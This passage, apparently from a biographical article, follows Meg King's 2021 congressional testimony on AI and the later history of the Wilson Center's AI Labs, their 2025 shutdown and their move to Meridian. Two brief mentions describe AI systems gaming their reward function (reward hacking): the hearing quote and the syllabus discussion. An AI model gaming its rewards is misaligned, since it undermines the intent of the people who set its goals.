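One remark that the transcript attributes to Miriam Vogel, the head of the nonprofit EqualAI, may be King's. Foster had asked King or Cooper whether AI should meet a higher standard than people do. After Cooper's answer, the transcript has Vogel citing a Wilson Center researcher as saying that autonomous agents optimize "the room, floor, and function that we give them." "Room, floor, and function" is evidently a mishearing of "reward function," which appears in a passage King quoted in her written statement. The transcriber may have confused the speakers, or Vogel may have been quoting King's statement. King discussed the testimony on Vogel's podcast, in an episode titled *Meg King of the Wilson Center*.

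Barry Loudermilk, a Georgia Republican, asked how rules could be both flexible and robust. King recommended setting measurable goals and continuing to ask questions about each system. She said the questions would change over time, but the big ones were much the same as the four in her written statement. Loudermilk had argued for thorough records of everything that goes into an algorithm. King thought records useful but warned that they become complicated quickly because developers often change the code and the weights. She preferred Broussard's idea of a "regulatory sandbox," a protected setting in which companies can test for bias and fix what they find.

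Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat who had once run a utility, asked the hardest questions. He had built an algorithm there that predicted revenue very well, though he had "no idea" how it worked. He imagined an investment fund whose algorithm detects that a massive human rights abuse is coming and bets against the businesses the abuse will hurt, without anyone at the fund understanding the trade. He asked how regulators could keep such systems auditable when a fund might make more money by evading the rules.

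King answered by describing the AI Lab's model for predicting late packages, which had about 10 variables. She said that changing the variables and their weights shows a user why the prediction changes. She recommended combining a measure of confidence with a model-agnostic check, and involving regulators from several sectors. Casten objected that this works with a limited number of known inputs, but that a neural network can have an effectively infinite number. He then asked about algorithmic trading and invited the other witnesses to respond. The transcript includes a reply credited to Vogel about auditing each algorithm in its context, but none from King.

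Casten was right about the package model. Ten variables with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, and a computer can try them all. But the number of possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels is more than 3,000 digits long. King could have replied that a method like LIME examines only cases close to the decision in question, so it doesn't need to try every possibility. That would help a rejected borrower, who knows which decision to ask about, much more than it would help a regulator trying to discover whether a fund's algorithm is doing something unethical that nobody has thought to look for.

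She also did not address the part of the question about funds that evade the rules, though it was close to her own opening argument. If competition discourages companies from slowing down for ethics, it will also discourage them from giving up a profitable model that nobody can explain.

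## Later roles, and the labs after King

King stopped directing STIP within about 15 months of the hearing. On January 19, 2023, the Wilson Center introduced Kellee Wicker as the program's "new director" in a video interview, *Science and Technology Innovation Program* (2023). The center's press release announcing Wicker's appointment is undated and does not mention King. The handover probably came in 2022, since the center was still calling Wicker new in January 2023, but an organization can call a director new for many months.

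Other evidence of the handover is weaker. The Wilson Center's *Executive Branch AI Lab*, an invitation to a series that began on September 16, 2022, names a program associate, Sophie Goguichvili, as the contact. King may have left by then, but an associate could have handled the applications even if she hadn't. The center's staff pages don't show when she left. One, in a copy from April 2026, lists her as "Former Director of the Science and Technology Innovation Program; Tech Labs Founder." Another, *Program Staff & Scholars*, still listed Wicker as director that month, a year after the center sent most of its staff home.

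King's Wilson Center profile includes projects on North America's competitive advantages and on critical infrastructure that depends on space, but none of the publications and events listed below it is about either subject. The profile also notes that the University of Pennsylvania named her one of 40 think tank leaders under 40. In May 2025 it still did not mention where she had gone next.

### Homeland Security and NVIDIA

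King's NVIDIA biography describes her as a former "senior executive" at the Department of Homeland Security. It is the only known source for the job, and it doesn't give her office, exact title, dates or duties.

She most likely held the job after leaving the Wilson Center. The NVIDIA biography lists it ahead of her jobs at the Pentagon and in Congress, apparently in reverse chronological order, and her Wilson Center profile includes those two jobs but not this one. That would place it between late 2021 and August 2026, the date of a copy of the NVIDIA page.

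In the federal government, "senior executive" often means a member of the Senior Executive Service, the layer of managers just below the president's top appointees. If the biography uses the phrase that way, King held a high rank, but she could have been either a career official or a political appointee, since the service includes both. The phrase may also be a loose description, like some of the titles in her other biographies. Both bills she had worked on for Harman gave the department new duties, one of them in cybersecurity, but there is no evidence that her job there involved either set of duties.

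The August 2026 copy of King's author page describes her, in the present tense, as director of technology policy and strategic engagement at NVIDIA. This is good evidence that she had joined by then, but weaker evidence that she was still there, because companies often keep author pages up after people leave. No start date is given.

The move put her on the industry side of the relationship between the labs and the companies that helped teach them. It also makes her current views harder to know. The copy of the author page shows a count of one published article by King but does not name it, so there is no argument to compare with her testimony. It is unclear whether she would still say, as she did in 2021, that companies have little incentive to build ethics into their products. NVIDIA sells AI chips and has a commercial interest in how governments treat them, but the company's policy positions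 are not evidence of what King thinks or what she worked on.

### The labs under Wicker

Wicker had been chief operating officer of the NewDEAL, a nonprofit that supports moderate state and local politicians. Her degrees are in public policy, Latin American studies, international studies and Spanish, but the center's announcement also mentions work in robotics, statistics and web design. In the January 2023 interview, she listed the labs among the program's current and future projects.

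The basic AI course changed little at first. The executive branch series in the fall of 2022 kept the online format of the 2020 course for congressional aides, and covered bias, China and new research as well as the basics.

The larger change was an advanced course for people who had already taken the basic one. An undated Wilson Center application form describes six in-person sessions, open only to alumni of the AI Lab:

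- frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models of the day
- AI safety and security
- deepfakes, disinformation and democracy
- AI and cybersecurity
- AI and scientific discovery
- AI and open source, which concerns models that anyone can download and alter

Places were scarce, so the center gave priority to applicants who could attend all six sessions and warned that it would probably not take several people from the same office. Spreading places across offices makes sense for a course meant to reach as much of the government as possible, though two trained colleagues might have influenced an office more than one could.

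The syllabus shows how far the subject had moved since King's testimony. By the mid-2020s Congress was hearing questions such as whether a company should release its most powerful model for anyone to download, which an aide can't judge just from knowing what a neural network is. One session also had safety in its title. In AI, safety usually covers harm a system causes without an attacker, such as the reward hacking King described in 2021, while security covers attacks. Nothing links King to the design of the advanced course, which probably came after her time.

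The form lists a January 10 deadline but no year. According to the Wilson Center page for the labs, the center took applications for the spring 2025 course from January 31 to March 7. So either there was an earlier advanced series or the center postponed this one.

The center planned three series for 2025, each with six two-hour sessions on Fridays, some in person. The advanced course would run from March 21 to May 2, a congressional AI Lab from May 16 to July 11, and an executive branch AI Lab from July 25 to September 5. The two AI Labs had the same weekly topics. The teachers may have adjusted the examples for each audience, or the main benefit of separate classes may have been that each group could talk freely without the other in the room.

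The one visible change from the 2024 syllabus was that a week on "Computational Governance" had replaced the week on bias, transparency and fairness. The new title is broad enough to include bias, so the center may have only renamed the week.

### The cuts of 2025

The advanced course had probably met twice when the Wilson Center stopped working.

Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, arrived at the Wilson Center in the week of March 31, 2025. Bravender (2025), in *Inside Trump's takedown of a prominent DC think tank*, reported that the center's Republican president then stepped down, fellows received termination notices, and the center canceled its planned events, including one on wildlife trafficking scheduled for April 3.

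Most employees went on leave that same Thursday, according to High North News' *Research Institute Wilson Center Shuts Down After Executive Order*. The third session of the advanced course was due the next afternoon. No cancellation notice seems to survive, but the session probably did not take place, since the staff were on leave and locked out of their email.

Employees would be paid while on leave but expected to lose their jobs soon, Daily Sabah reported. Five posts would remain, the minimum under the center's charter: a president, two federal employees and two researchers on fellowships. None of these posts was for running seminars. Alison Parker, a senior program associate in STIP, left the center that April after a period on loan to the White House science office, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alison Parker*.

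The website stayed online after the program ended. In October 2025 the labs page still invited congressional staff to "Apply now" for the summer course, whose deadline had passed on May 2.

### The Tech Labs at Meridian

Wicker went to the Meridian International Center, a nonpartisan organization in Washington that has promoted diplomacy since 1960. Meridian named her vice president for technology, innovation and space in an undated announcement, *Meridian Expands Senior Leadership to Drive Strategic Growth and Global Engagement*. Meridian now runs a program called the Tech Labs.

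The Meridian labs are almost certainly the Wilson Center's program under a new host. Meridian International Center's *The Meridian Tech Labs* dates the classes to 2016, the year King's first seminar series opened at the Wilson Center. It also reuses some of the old program's wording, including the aim to "demystify the most pressing topics" and the answer telling applicants they need not work on technology. Participants must still attend five of six sessions.

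It is unclear whether the Wilson Center formally transferred the labs to Meridian. A transfer would normally involve an agreement about the name, the teaching materials and the alumni records, but neither Meridian's description of the labs nor its announcement about Wicker mentions one. The description also omits the Wilson Center and King. The simplest explanation is that Wicker brought the program with her, with or without a contract between the two institutions.

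Meridian's alumni count supports the same conclusion. It claims 1,500 alumni, a number it could hardly reach without including the Wilson Center's graduates. Even so, the increase from the more than 1,200 participants the Wilson Center reported by early 2025 is surprisingly large. At the old limit of 25 people per series, 300 more people would fill 12 series in less than two years, a faster pace than the labs had averaged before losing their host. Meridian may teach larger classes, the Wilson Center's figure may have been out of date, or the two may count differently.

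The advanced course that Meridian scheduled for the fall of 2026 was close to the one the cuts had interrupted:

| | Wilson Center, spring 2025 | Meridian, fall 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | March 21 to May 2 | September 25 to November 6 |
| Sessions | Six Fridays, 2 to 4 p.m., some in person | Six Fridays, 2 to 4 p.m., all in person |
| Entry | Alumni of the center's AI Lab, according to the undated form | Current US government staff who have taken Meridian's AI Lab or can show other training in AI |
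| Topics | Frontier AI, safety and security, open source, science, cybersecurity, deepfakes | Cybersecurity, science, economic effects, safety, deepfakes |

The Meridian International Center's listing for the course adds economic effects to the list of subjects. It omits frontier development and open source, but Meridian's general description of the course includes both, so they may have been left out to keep the listing short. Participants also test AI models on realistic problems. This improves on King's exercise with late packages, because an aide who has watched a current model fail at a familiar task knows better what to ask the company that sells it.

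The entry rule is looser than the Wilson Center's. Someone who learned about AI elsewhere can now start with the advanced course, which suits 2026 better than requiring every applicant to begin with "AI 101." Graduates of the Wilson Center's AI Lab would presumably qualify through that training, though the listing doesn't mention them.

Meridian also offers the basic AI Lab, which includes sessions on national security and China, and a Cybersecurity Lab. King began with cybersecurity, but the Wilson Center's 2025 schedule had no series on it. All the labs remain free. Applicants must send a résumé, and Meridian strongly encourages a letter of recommendation.

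The main change is that Meridian also admits diplomats, including people from foreign embassies and international organizations, whereas the Wilson Center took only US government staff. In 2026 Meridian advertised a pilot Diplomatic AI Lab for them. The pilot shortens the course to two consecutive days, both compulsory, and covers AI safety and the diplomacy of setting international rules for AI.

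This fits Meridian's mission but changes the purpose of the training. King's labs were meant to help Congress, and later federal agencies, do their jobs with less dependence on outside experts. A lab for diplomats is partly a way for governments to learn the same vocabulary before they negotiate. Teaching congressional aides and diplomats separately also helps because an aide may be less willing to admit confusion about AI, or to discuss a weakness in American systems, in front of a foreign official.
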